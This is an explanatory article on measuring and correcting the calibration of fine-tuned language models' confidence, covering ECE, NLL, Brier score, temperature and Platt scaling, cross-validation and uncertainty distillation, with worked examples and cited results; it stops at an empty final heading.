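# Calibrating language-model confidence: held-out validation data or distillation on the training data

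## What does it mean for a language model's confidence to be calibrated?

A language model's confidence is the probability it assigns to the answer it gives, and the model is calibrated when that probability matches how often such answers are right. For example, about 80% of the answers a calibrated model gives with confidence 0.8 are correct. A calibrated model can still be inaccurate. If it gets half its questions wrong, it is calibrated as long as it assigns a probability of 0.5 to each answer. Calibration matters when people act on the confidence as well as the answer. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of automated diagnosis, where a case should pass to a human doctor when the system's confidence is low. An overconfident system would fail to pass on some of the cases it gets wrong, because its confidence in them is too high.

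Language models often become overconfident when developers adapt them to a task with a small set of examples. The usual corrections need more labelled examples that were not used in training. A newer approach is meant to produce reliable confidence from the training examples alone.

### Reading confidence from a multiple-choice answer

Multiple-choice questions are the simplest case. Winogrande, a set of fill-in-the-blank sentences that test common sense, has an item in which Ian offers to eat Dennis's menudo, a tripe soup, because somebody despises eating intestine. The options are A) Ian and B) Dennis. After processing the question, a language model computes a raw score, called a logit, for every word or word fragment that could come next. Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Models*, keep only the logits of the option letters. The softmax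 function then turns these into probabilities that sum to one:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_k$ is the logit of option $k$. The model's answer is the option with the largest probability, and its confidence is that probability.

Suppose a question has four options, A to D, with logits 2, 1, 0 and −1. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72, 1 and 0.37, and dividing each by the total gives probabilities of 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03. The model answers A with confidence 0.64. If every logit doubles, the answer is still A because its logit is still the largest, but the confidence rises to 0.86 because the gaps between the logits have grown.

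One can also ask a model to state its confidence. *Dist2ill* (Zhao, Tsang and colleagues, 2025) cites extensive evidence that these self-reports are often badly miscalibrated, particularly on hard reasoning problems.

### Measuring calibration

Guo and colleagues define perfect calibration as

$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = c) = c \quad \text{for every } c \text{ between 0 and 1,}$$

where $\hat{Y}$ is the model's answer, $Y$ the true answer and $\hat{P}$ the confidence. The probability runs over a whole population of questions, so calibration belongs to a model and a population together. A model can be calibrated on school science and overconfident on law.

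No finite test can check the definition exactly, since confidence varies continuously and hardly any two answers share the same value. The common workaround sorts answers into bins of similar confidence and compares, within each bin, the average confidence with the fraction of right answers. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

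$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $n$ is the number of answers, $M$ is the number of bins, and $B_m$ is the set of answers in bin $m$. If five answers have confidence 0.9, five have confidence 0.6, and three of each five are right, accuracy is 0.6 in both bins. The gap between confidence and accuracy is then 0.3 in the 0.9 bin and zero in the 0.6 bin. Each bin holds half the answers, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.15.

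ECE is the most widely quoted measure of calibration, but it can mislead badly on its own, because a model that always reports its average accuracy scores perfectly. *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025) gives the example of a model that labels each of ten animals a cat with confidence 0.7. Seven are cats, so the ECE is zero. But the two dogs and the toad get the same confidence as the cats, so the confidence doesn't help pick out the doubtful cases.

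The choice of bins also affects the result. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) points out that errors in opposite directions can cancel inside one bin. If four of the five answers at 0.6 in the example above were right, two bins would have gaps of 0.2 and 0.3, giving an ECE of 0.25. A single bin for all ten answers would have an average confidence of 0.75 and an accuracy of 0.7, giving an ECE of 0.05 for the same answers. Very narrow bins hold few answers each, so the accuracy in each bin is mostly noise. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) also notes that ECE tends to fall as the number of test examples grows, even when the calibration stays the same.

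The error introduced by binning can be modest in practice. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) recomputed ECE with between 5 and 25 bins for two language models on exam questions in many languages. With ten or more bins, ECE on the non-English questions stayed between 22.8% and 23.3% for LLaMA-3 and between 26.8% and 28.3% for Aya. A ten-point difference between two methods is therefore much less suspect than a difference of about one point.

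Two other measures need no bins. The negative log-likelihood (NLL) is the average of minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true answer:

$$\text{NLL} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(y_i \mid x_i)$$

Here $x_i$ is a question and $y_i$ its true answer. A true answer with probability 0.9 adds 0.105 to the sum, one with probability 0.5 adds 0.693, and one with probability 0.001 adds 6.9. A few very confident mistakes can thus dominate the whole score. The Brier score is the average squared distance between the model's probabilities and the ideal ones, which put 1 on the true answer and 0 on the rest:

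$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{k}\bigl(p_k(x_i) - \mathbf{1}[y_i = k]\bigr)^2$$

The Brier score cannot exceed 2 for any one question, so it penalizes a very confident mistake less than negative log-likelihood (NLL) does. Both are proper scoring rules, meaning that their expected values are lowest only when the model's probabilities equal the true ones.

NLL and the Brier score also reward a model for telling easy questions from hard ones. For example, two models might each answer twenty two-option questions and get fourteen right. The first gives every answer a confidence of 0.7. The second gives 0.9 to ten answers, nine of which are right, and 0.5 to the other ten, five of which are right. Both models have an ECE of zero, but the first has an NLL of 0.61 and a Brier score of 0.42, while the second has lower, and therefore better, scores of 0.51 and 0.34.

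However, NLL and Brier mix accuracy and calibration, so a model can improve on them by becoming more accurate, even if its calibration doesn't improve. AUROC measures only ranking. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, and *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) observes that it stays the same if a model inflates all its confidences equally. It is therefore worth reading ECE alongside accuracy and either NLL or Brier.

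### Fine-tuning, and why it produces overconfidence

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on examples of a particular task. Researchers divide the labelled examples into three sets. They use the training set to adjust the model's weights, and the held-out validation set, which is kept out of that process, to make later choices, such as when to stop training or how far to correct the confidence. They use the test set only to measure the result. Guo and colleagues assume that all three sets come from the same distribution, but this assumption often fails once a model is in use.

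*Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for uncertainty methods in fine-tuned models, uses 640 training examples, 30,164 validation examples and 1,267 test examples for the small version of Winogrande. The dataset came without a validation split, so the researchers built one from examples that appear only in its largest training set. Someone with only 640 labelled examples would not have these extra examples for validation. The benchmark's split of ARC-Challenge, a set of hard school science questions, is closer to ordinary conditions, with 1,119 training, 299 validation and 1,172 test examples.

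Most of the experiments on this subject fine-tune with low-rank adaptation (LoRA). LoRA leaves an original weight matrix $W_0$ as it is and adds the product of two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, so that a layer with input $x$ computes

$$h = W_0 x + BAx.$$

Training changes only $A$ and $B$. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, at rank 8, they contain 65,536 numbers, compared with almost 17 million in the full matrix. Yang and colleagues trained about 6 million numbers for Llama-2-7B, which has 7 billion weights.

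Even 6 million adjustable numbers are enough to fit a few hundred answers exactly. Fine-tuning lowers the NLL on the training set, and Guo and colleagues explain that once the model answers nearly all the training questions correctly, it can lower the NLL further only by raising its confidence. In the four-option example above, if A is the true answer, doubling the logits cuts the loss from 0.44 to 0.15, although the model has learned nothing new about the question. The model gets so few training questions wrong that this inflation hardly raises the loss on any of them. It will get some new questions wrong, and the inflated logits will then put almost all the probability on a wrong answer.

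Guo and colleagues observed the process in an image classifier. Late in training, its error on test images fell from 29% to 27% while its test NLL got worse. The network's confidence was becoming less reliable even as its accuracy improved.

Samplawski and colleagues report the same split between accuracy and NLL for language models. The table shows their results before and after ordinary LoRA fine-tuning, with rows ordered from the smallest training set to the largest. Lower NLL is better.

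| Dataset | Training examples | Accuracy, before → after | NLL, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winogrande-small (common sense) | 640 | 0.511 → 0.760 | 1.656 → 2.614 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 1,119 | 0.912 → 0.918 | 0.947 → 0.833 |
| MathVerse (mathematics with diagrams) | 1,465 | 0.502 → 0.513 | 1.749 → 4.757 |
| SLAKE (radiology images) | 1,681 | 0.789 → 0.892 | 0.778 → 0.980 |
| Circuit Logic (Boolean circuits) | 10,000 | 0.387 → 0.842 | 2.007 → 0.294 |
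| SymbolicRegressionQA (matching formulas to plots) | 10,000 | 0.673 → 0.966 | 1.918 → 0.092 |

On Winogrande-small, fine-tuning raises the model's accuracy from roughly chance to 76%, but its NLL worsens by more than half, to 2.614. Assigning 0.5 to each of the two options would give an NLL of 0.693, and a model with 76% accuracy that assigned 0.76 to every answer it chose would score about 0.55. The ECE after fine-tuning is 0.227, so if the model is overconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence is close to 0.99.

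ARC-Challenge does not show this worsening. Its NLL improves a little, from 0.947 to 0.833, and its accuracy hardly changes. The model could probably already answer most of the questions correctly, which leaves few mistakes where inflated confidence would raise the NLL. It is still not well calibrated after fine-tuning. Its ECE is 0.079, and a model that put 0.91 on each answer it chose and divided the rest equally among the other three options would have an NLL of about 0.4.

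Both measures improve on the two datasets with 10,000 training examples, which suggests that the amount of data matters a good deal. Winogrande allows a cleaner comparison, because its training sets are nested and share one test set. The fine-tuned model's ECE is 0.264 with 160 training examples, 0.227 with 640, 0.170 with 2,558 and 0.053 with 10,234. But Samplawski and colleagues by default train for 5,000 steps of four examples, whatever the size of the training set. That comes to about 125 passes over the smallest set and two over the largest, so some of the overconfidence may come from repetition rather than from a lack of data.

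The problem affects more than one model. Yang and colleagues found an ECE of 31.2 percentage points on Winogrande-small for the older Llama-2-7B, at an accuracy of 67.4%. The problem can also arise without a small dataset. In *SupportCal*, Luo, Lin and colleagues (2026) found that base models were generally better calibrated than the versions that developers had trained further to follow instructions. On medical exam questions, the instruction-trained Gemma3-4B had an ECE of 50 percentage points.

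### Two ways to correct it

Temperature scaling, the most common correction, divides all of a trained model's logits by one positive number, which developers choose to minimize the negative log-likelihood (NLL) on a held-out validation set. This changes the model's confidence but not its answers, because the logits stay in the same order.

Uncertainty distillation uses the training set and a Bayesian teacher, which is a model with a probability distribution over its weights. The teacher averages its predictions on the training set over several samples of those weights. An ordinary student model learns to reproduce the averaged probabilities and then needs only one pass per question.

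## Why can a model's confidence not simply be corrected on its training data?

Fitting the temperature to the training set, which already has labels, avoids setting examples aside but can make the overconfidence worse. The temperature is a single number and can hardly memorize anything, but the model has already memorized the labels, so its accuracy on the training set is misleadingly high.

### A worked example

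Suppose a model answers two-option questions, and the logit of the option it chooses is always 4 higher than the other. Its confidence is then the same on every question:

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-4}} = 0.982$$

On new questions it is right 80% of the time, so it is overconfident by 18 percentage points. Dividing the logits by a temperature $T$ shrinks the margin from 4 to $4/T$ and changes the confidence to $c_T = 1/(1+e^{-4/T})$. If a fraction $a$ of the answers are right, the negative log-likelihood (NLL) is

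$$L(T) = -a\log c_T - (1-a)\log(1-c_T).$$

This is lowest when $c_T = a$. In other words, the best temperature makes the confidence equal to the accuracy on whatever examples the developer used to fit it. Solving for $T$ gives

$$T = \frac{4}{\log\frac{a}{1-a}}.$$

With an accuracy of 80%, $T$ is 4/log 4, or 2.89, and the confidence falls to 0.8, matching the accuracy. But if the model gets 99% of its training questions right, fitting on the training set gives a $T$ of 4/log 99, or 0.87. A temperature below 1 enlarges the logits, so this raises the confidence of an already overconfident model to 0.99.

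The table shows how the result depends on accuracy on the examples used for fitting. The last two columns are for new questions, where accuracy is always 80%.

| Examples used to fit $T$ | Accuracy on them | $T$ | Confidence afterwards | ECE on new questions | NLL on new questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1 | 0.982 | 0.182 | 0.82 |
| New questions | 80% | 2.89 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Training set | 95% | 1.36 | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.64 |
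| Training set | 99% | 0.87 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.93 |
| Training set | 99.9% | 0.58 | 0.999 | 0.199 | 1.38 |
| Training set | 100% | tends to 0 | tends to 1 | tends to 0.2 | grows without limit |

At a training accuracy of 95%, the fitted temperature removes only a small part of the overconfidence. It makes the overconfidence worse once training accuracy passes 98.2%, the model's original confidence. Fine-tuning on a small dataset often raises training accuracy above that level.

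A real model's margin varies from question to question, but the last row of the table still holds. If every training answer is right, enlarging the logits keeps lowering the NLL, as it does during fine-tuning, so no positive temperature minimizes it.

An older correction called Platt scaling has the same problem. It turns a classifier's score $f$ into a probability using the curve $1/(1+e^{Af+B})$, with $A$ and $B$ fitted to labelled examples. Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana (2005) point out in *Predicting Good Probabilities With Supervised Learning* that if the classifier separates its training examples perfectly, the curve fitted to those same examples becomes a step that outputs only 0 or 1. They conclude that the curve needs to be fitted to an independent set of examples.

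Softening the training labels keeps the fitted temperature from falling toward zero, but it doesn't make the model's confidence match its accuracy on new questions. Platt's method replaces the labels 1 and 0 with $(N_+ + 1)/(N_+ + 2)$ and $1/(N_- + 2)$, where $N_+$ and $N_-$ are the numbers of positive and negative examples. Lin, Lin and Weng prove in *A Note on Platt’s Probabilistic Outputs for Support Vector Machines* that a best fit then always exists. With 320 examples of each kind, the targets are 0.997 and 0.003. If the model in the worked example got all 640 right, these targets would give a temperature of 0.69 and a confidence of 0.997. That confidence depends only on the number of training examples, so it would be the same whether the model got 80% or 60% of new questions right.

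### Why held-out examples are different

The underlying reason is that training breaks exchangeability. Random quantities are exchangeable if shuffling their order leaves their joint distribution unchanged. If a developer collects 1,000 examples from one source and picks 640 at random for training, all 1,000 are exchangeable with each other and with future examples from that source. But the trained weights depend on the 640 training examples, including their labels, and not on the other 360.

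Given the trained model, each held-out example still has the same distribution as a future one, so the expected loss at any fixed temperature is the same for both. This does not hold for the training examples, because training fits the weights to their labels. The model's predictions therefore match those labels more often than they will match new ones.

Suppose someone labels 640 two-option questions by tossing a coin, and a model memorizes all the labels. Its training accuracy is 100%, so fitting the temperature on the training set drives the temperature towards zero and the confidence towards 1. On held-out questions labeled the same way, the model is right about half the time. Fitting the temperature on those questions drives it up without limit and brings the confidence down to about 0.5, which is correct. The results differ only because the model trained on the first set.

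The example also rules out more sophisticated corrections that use only the training labels and the model's outputs on the training questions. A second model might learn a genuine rule and get all 640 of its training questions right with exactly the same logits. Any such correction would treat the two models alike, even though the first should end up with a confidence of 0.5 and the second with a confidence close to 1. A developer needs other information to tell them apart.

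The *Probability calibration* guide for scikit-learn, a widely used machine-learning library, recommends fitting the correction on data independent of the training set, because fitting it to the model's outputs on its training data gives probabilities closer to 0 and 1 than they should be.

### The calibration generalization gap

How far a model's calibration differs between training and test data is something researchers can measure. Carrell, Mallinar and colleagues (2022), in *The Calibration Generalization Gap*, start from a simple inequality:

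$$\text{TestECE} \le \text{TrainECE} + \lvert\text{TestECE} - \text{TrainECE}\rvert$$

The last term is the calibration generalization gap. They make two empirical claims about networks trained in the usual way, by minimizing NLL. One is that the ECE on the training set is close to zero, even early in training when the network still makes many mistakes. The other is that the calibration gap is no larger than the ordinary generalization gap, which is the difference between the error rates on test and training data:

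$$\lvert\text{TestECE} - \text{TrainECE}\rvert \le \lvert\text{TestError} - \text{TrainError}\rvert$$

If both claims hold, almost none of the miscalibration appears on the training set, and a network can be badly calibrated on new data only if it is also much less accurate there than on the training set.

The main experiments used small synthetic images of cars and trucks from a collection of five million training images, which made it possible to compare repeated data with fresh data. In one condition, a network trained for 100 passes over the same 10,000 images. In the other, it trained for just as long but saw new images in every pass, one million in all. The experiments used no pretrained weights or data augmentation, so that the networks could easily fit the repeated images.

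For about the first 1,000 training steps on repeated images, a vision transformer was well calibrated on both the training and test sets, with an ECE below 0.05 on each, although its test error was still above 20%. After that, test error kept falling, but the network began to give most of its predictions a confidence of 0.9 or more, and its test ECE rose. By about step 4,000, the training error and training ECE were approaching zero, while the test ECE was close to the test error.

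A network that has memorized its training set and gives every answer a confidence of 1 has a training ECE of zero. On new data its confidence is still 1, so its ECE is 1 minus its accuracy, which is its error rate.

With fresh images, test ECE stayed at or below about 0.05 over a wide range of test errors. Carrell and colleagues also trained eight networks on repeated sets of 500 to 10,000 images, and test ECE rose roughly in line with test error. The bound held throughout training for several kinds of network, and the pattern was similar with ten image classes instead of two.

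The bound is an observed regularity, not a theorem, and Carrell and colleagues say that neither claim is universally true. An exception is easy to construct. Suppose a model gives half its answers a confidence of 0.9 and the other half 0.5. On the training set, 90% of the first half and 50% of the second are right, so its training ECE is zero. On the test set, 70% of each half are right. Overall accuracy is 70% on both sets, so the generalization gap is zero, but the test ECE is 0.2. The experiments suggest that ordinary training rarely produces such models.

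These were image classifiers trained from scratch, and fine-tuned language models may behave differently. Yang and colleagues' results for Llama-2-7B allow an indirect check. They fine-tuned the model with LoRA for 5,000 steps of four examples each, or about 31 passes over the 640 examples of Winogrande-small. If the model had memorized its training answers and become almost certain of every answer it gave, its test ECE should be only slightly below its test error.

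| Dataset | Test error (%) | Test ECE (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Winogrande-small | 32.6 | 31.2 |
| ARC-Challenge | 33.7 | 31.0 |
| ARC-Easy (easier science questions) | 15.3 | 13.4 |
| Winogrande-medium | 26.6 | 23.0 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 21.3 | 16.1 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 13.9 | 4.0 |

On the first four datasets, the ECE is between 86% and 96% of the error rate, which is close to the worst case for a model that has memorized its training set. A temperature fitted on the training set would probably have been useless or harmful there. On BoolQ, an ECE of 4.0 points with an accuracy of 86.1% means that the model's average confidence can't have been above about 90%, so it was not fully confident in every answer.

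### Scoring each example with a model that did not train on it

Every labelled example can still be used for both training and calibration, as long as no model is calibrated on examples it trained on. *Probabilistic Outputs for Support Vector Machines and Comparisons to Regularized Likelihood Methods* (Platt, 1999) describes why calibrating a support vector machine on its training examples is a problem. A support vector machine is a classifier that outputs a score rather than a probability. Training pushes many of the training examples to a score of exactly 1 or −1, at the edge of the margin between the classes, and new examples are unlikely to follow the same pattern.

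One remedy was to hold out 30% of the data. Another was to cross-validate by splitting the data into three parts, training on two, scoring the third, and repeating until every part had been scored. The extreme form of cross-validation leaves out one example at a time, which requires as many training runs as there are examples.

If 640 examples are split into five parts, each of five models trains on 512 examples and scores the other 128. This gives 640 scores, each from a model that never saw that example's label. scikit-learn offers two ways to use them. The default fits a separate correction to each of the five models and averages their corrected probabilities. The alternative pools all the scores, fits one correction, and applies it to a sixth model trained on all 640 examples.

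The pooled version gives a single model to use, but the correction comes from models trained on a fifth less data. Those models are probably a little less accurate and more overconfident than the final one, so the fitted temperature may be slightly too high. The effect should be small, since even quadrupling the training examples from 160 to 640 lowered ECE only modestly in the Winogrande results of Samplawski and colleagues.

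The averaging version avoids this mismatch and, according to scikit-learn, is usually slightly more accurate, but it runs five models on every question. Averaging also tends to pull probabilities away from 0 and 1, as Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana explain for averaged decision trees, so the combined model may be somewhat underconfident even if each of the five is well calibrated.

The main drawback for language models is the time that repeated fine-tuning takes. Yang and colleagues measured 8,287 seconds, or about 2.3 hours, for 10,000 steps of LoRA fine-tuning on Winogrande-small. Five such runs and a final one on all the data would take nearly 14 hours, or about 11.5 hours if the developer shortens each of the five in proportion to its smaller training set. This is manageable for a 7-billion-weight model and a few hundred examples, but it still takes five or six times as long as fine-tuning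 once.

### Training that sees each example only once

Training data can also show how a model will perform on new data if the model sees each example only once. Each training step computes the model's predictions for a batch of examples and then adjusts the weights to fit those examples. During a single pass over the data, the weights at step $t$ depend only on earlier batches, so the new batch is still held-out data when the model scores it. The average loss over recent batches is therefore a fair estimate of the loss on new data.

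An example is no longer held-out once the model has trained on it. But if the dataset is very large and has few duplicates, each example changes the weights only slightly, and the model does almost as well on unseen examples as on those it has trained on. *The Calibration Generalization Gap* provides direct evidence for this in images, where networks that saw fresh images in every pass had a calibration gap close to zero. *What You See is What You Get* (2022) gives a formal version of the argument. If a broad class of statistical tests gives similar average results on a classifier's training and test data, its binned calibration error is also similar on both.

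Pretraining, the first and largest stage of a language model's training, is close to this situation when the developer goes through a huge body of text about once. Consistent with this, Yang and colleagues remark, citing earlier work, that large pretrained models seem reasonably well calibrated. Single-pass training may not be the reason, though, since pretraining differs from fine-tuning in many other ways.

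Fine-tuning on a small dataset does not avoid the problem in this way. The first pass over 640 examples gives 640 scores on examples the model has not yet trained on, but the model is still changing quickly. Those scores reflect its confidence early in training, while a developer needs to correct the confidence of the final model. The developer could stop after one pass, but with batches of four that is only 160 steps, which may be too few to learn the task. From the second pass onwards, the model has already trained on every example it scores.

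### What this means for distillation

Uncertainty distillation uses the training set without either of these workarounds. The teacher has already fitted the training labels, and Zhao and colleagues use no further labels to train the student, so training the student adds no new information about how often the model is right. They explicitly assume that the teacher's probabilities are reliable. If the teacher is overconfident, a student that copies it perfectly will be just as overconfident.

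The correction must therefore come from something other than the fit to the training labels. In a Bayesian teacher it comes from a prior, a probability distribution that the developer specifies over the weights before training. Many settings of the weights may fit 640 labels almost equally well, and the prior determines how much each counts in the teacher's average. Where their predictions differ, the average is less confident than a single model.

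The developer still has to decide how widely the prior spreads the weights. Yang and colleagues choose this from the training set alone, using the probability that the model assigns to all the training labels when it averages over the prior. At first sight this looks like the mistake in the worked example, but the probability of $n$ labels $y_1, \dots, y_n$ given their questions $X$ can be written as a product:

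$$P(y_1,\dots,y_n \mid X) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(y_i \mid y_1,\dots,y_{i-1}, X)$$

Each factor is the probability of a label given only the labels before it, much as in single-pass training, so memorizing a label does not raise its factor. But Yang and colleagues can only approximate this quantity, using an approximation around weights that have already been fitted to every label. The result also depends on the form of prior they chose.

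In the worked example, the model was right on 99% of its training questions and 80% of new ones. For the student to carry the right confidence over to new questions, the teacher must give it a confidence of about 0.8 on the training questions, even though the teacher has already seen their answers. This leaves open whether a prior can produce that number without held-out labels.

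## How do corrections fitted on held-out data work, and how much data do they need?

With held-out labels, a developer can directly measure how often a model is right on questions it has not trained on, then adjust its confidence without changing the model itself. Corrections differ mainly in how many parameters they fit, which largely determines how many labels they need.

### Temperature scaling, step by step

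Guo and colleagues introduced temperature scaling as a calibration method in 2017. Dividing by a temperature was already common in statistical mechanics and in distillation, but they knew of no earlier use of it for calibration. The procedure has four steps:

1. Finish training the model and freeze its weights.
2. Run it once on each of the $n$ held-out questions, and save the logits $z_{i,k}$ and the true answer $y_i$.
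3. Find the temperature that minimizes the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of the true answers:

$$\hat{T} = \arg\min_{T>0}\; -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\frac{e^{z_{i,y_i}/T}}{\sum_k e^{z_{i,k}/T}}$$

4. In use, divide the logits of every new question by $\hat{T}$ before applying the softmax.

Step 3 uses the saved logits, so the model does not have to run again. It searches for a single number, which takes a fraction of a second.

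Setting the derivative of the NLL to zero shows what the search finds. At the best temperature,

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\sum_k p_{i,k}(T)\,z_{i,k} \;=\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_i z_{i,y_i},$$

where $p_{i,k}(T)$ is the probability of option $k$ after scaling. The right side is the average logit of the true answers. The left side is what that average would be if the scaled probabilities were correct. An overconfident model puts too much probability on high logits, so the left side is too large at $T = 1$, and raising $T$ lowers it until the two sides match. In the worked example of the previous section, the chosen option has a logit of 4 and the other can be set to 0. The condition then becomes $4c_T = 4a$, which again makes the confidence equal to the accuracy.

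A best temperature does not always exist. If the model makes no mistakes on the held-out questions, $T$ tends to zero. This can easily happen with a very small held-out set, since a model with 95% accuracy has a 36% chance of answering 20 questions all correctly. The true answers also need higher logits, on average, than the options as a whole, or $T$ grows without limit.

Temperature scaling leaves the model's answers unchanged. With $T = 2$, the logits 2, 1, 0 and −1 become 1, 0.5, 0 and −0.5, and the probabilities go from 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03 to 0.46, 0.28, 0.17 and 0.10, so option A is still the most probable.

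If there are more than two options, however, temperature scaling can change how questions rank by confidence. Suppose one question has logits 3, 0, 0 and 0, and another has 1.5, 0, −8.5 and −8.5. The model's confidence is 0.87 on the first and 0.82 on the second. At a temperature of 3, the order reverses, with confidences of 0.48 and 0.60. Temperature scaling can therefore change AUROC slightly, although it cannot change accuracy.

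### Corrections that fit more numbers

Platt scaling, the two-number curve from the previous section, also works on a network's logits when a question has two options. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) notes that temperature scaling is the special case in which the constant $B$ is zero. A nonzero $B$ moves every probability towards the same option, so it can correct a model that favours option A regardless of the question, but it can also push a probability across 0.5 and change the answer.

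Two extensions cover questions with $K$ options. Matrix scaling replaces the logit vector $z$ with $Wz + b$, where $W$ is a full matrix and $b$ a vector of shifts. Vector scaling keeps only the diagonal of $W$, so each option gets its own multiplier and shift.

Histogram binning sorts the held-out answers into bins by confidence and replaces every confidence in a bin with the fraction of those answers that were right. If 80% of the held-out answers with confidence between 0.9 and 1 are right, every later answer in that range gets a confidence of 0.8. Equal-width bins work poorly for fine-tuned models because most answers may fall in the top bin and leave the others almost empty. Bins with equal numbers of answers avoid this. With either kind of bin, all the answers in a bin get the same confidence, so the method discards any differences between their original confidences.

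Isotonic regression also produces a step function, but it chooses the positions of the steps from the data, requiring only that the corrected confidence never fall as the original confidence rises. Suppose six held-out answers, in order of rising confidence, are right, wrong, right, right, wrong and right. The best non-decreasing fit gives the lowest two a confidence of 1/2, the next three 2/3, and the highest 1, which is complete certainty based on a single correct answer.

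| Correction | Numbers fitted | What goes wrong with few labels |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 1 | $T$ tends to zero if every held-out answer is right |
| Platt scaling | 2 | The curve becomes a step if the scores separate the labels perfectly |
| Vector scaling | $2K$ | Rare options get unreliable multipliers and shifts |
| Matrix scaling | $K^2 + K$ | The correction memorizes the held-out set |
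| Histogram binning | One per bin | Each bin's accuracy is mostly noise |
| Isotonic regression | One per step, with the steps chosen from the data | Steps rest on one or two answers and can reach 0 or 1 |

Guo and colleagues compared these corrections on image and text classifiers. The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE), in percentage points, for four of their nineteen models.

| Dataset | Held-out examples | Uncorrected | Temperature | Histogram | Isotonic | Matrix |
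|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (images, 100 classes) | 5,000 | 16.53 | 1.26 | 2.66 | 4.99 | 25.49 |
| Birds (images, 200 species) | 2,897 | 9.19 | 1.85 | 4.34 | 5.22 | 21.13 |
| 20 News (articles, 20 topics) | 2,259 | 8.02 | 4.11 | 3.60 | 5.52 | 9.10 |
| SST Binary (film reviews, 2 classes) | 872 | 6.63 | 1.84 | 1.93 | 1.65 | 1.84 |

Matrix scaling made calibration much worse on CIFAR-100, where it fitted 10,100 numbers to 5,000 images. On the film reviews, which have two classes, it had only six numbers to fit and did as well as temperature scaling. Vector scaling learned nearly the same multiplier for every class, which is in effect a single temperature. Guo and colleagues concluded that these networks' miscalibration was simple enough for one number to correct.

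Temperature scaling had the lowest ECE on ten of the fifteen image models. It was not the best method on any of the four text models, but it was always within a point of the best. These were small classifiers that predate large language models, and each task had one fairly uniform kind of input. A single temperature is less likely to be enough when the inputs are more varied.

### How many labels a correction needs

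A held-out set is a sample, so the accuracy on it differs from the true accuracy by chance. The typical size of this difference, the standard error, is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}}$$

for true accuracy $a$ and $n$ labels. About two thirds of samples fall within one standard error of the true value. In the worked example, the model is right on 80% of new questions and the correct temperature is 2.89. The table shows how closely different numbers of labels determine it, along with the error of histogram binning when the same labels are spread over ten equal bins.

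| Held-out labels | Standard error of the corrected confidence | Temperatures within one standard error | Standard error in each of ten bins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.057 | 2.24 to 3.76 | 0.18 |
| 200 | 0.028 | 2.54 to 3.28 | 0.09 |
| 1,000 | 0.013 | 2.73 to 3.06 | 0.04 |
| 5,000 | 0.006 | 2.81 to 2.96 | 0.02 |

The model was overconfident by 18 percentage points before correction. Even 50 labels would usually bring that down to about 6 points or less, and 200 labels to about 3. Each further halving of the error takes four times as many labels. Histogram binning with 1,000 labels has 100 answers in each bin, which gives a standard error of 0.04 per bin. It would need 10,000 labels to match the precision that temperature scaling reaches with 1,000.

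Margins vary in real data, which raises the error somewhat. With two options, the fitted temperature matches average confidence to accuracy only when each answer is weighted by its margin, so a few answers with very large margins can dominate the fit.

The same formula suggests that modest held-out sets would remove most of the overconfidence in Samplawski and colleagues' fine-tuned models. On Winogrande-small, holding back 128 of the 640 examples would give a standard error of about 3.8 points, compared with an ECE of 22.7. On ARC-Challenge, the 299 validation examples give a standard error of 1.6 points, compared with an ECE of 7.9. These figures cover only sampling error. They assume that one temperature suits all the questions, and they exclude any accuracy the model loses by training on fewer examples.

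Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, derived how the number of labels needed grows as the target calibration error shrinks. They measure calibration error as the root-mean-square gap between confidence and accuracy. To reduce it to $\epsilon$, scaling methods such as Platt scaling need a number of labels proportional to $1/\epsilon^2$, while histogram binning with $B$ bins needs a number proportional to $B/\epsilon^2$. Binning needs the extra factor of $B$ because each bin's accuracy is estimated only from the labels in that bin. These results leave the constants unspecified, so they don't give the number of labels a particular model needs. The result for scaling also holds only if some curve in the chosen family has an error as low as $\epsilon$, so more labels won't help temperature scaling reach that error if no single temperature fits well enough.

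Kumar and colleagues also proposed a hybrid called the scaling-binning calibrator. The developer splits the held-out data into three parts, fits a smooth curve on the first, uses the second to choose bins with equal numbers of answers, and uses the third to average the curve's values within each bin. Those averages become the corrected confidences. Averaging the curve is much less noisy than averaging the labels. At 80% accuracy, labels are 0 or 1 with a standard deviation of 0.4, while the curve might only range from 0.78 to 0.82 within the bin. The number of held-out answers needed falls to roughly $B + 1/\epsilon^2$. With 1,000 held-out images from CIFAR-10, a ten-class dataset, and 100 bins per class, the hybrid had 35% lower calibration error than histogram binning.

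### Checking that the correction worked

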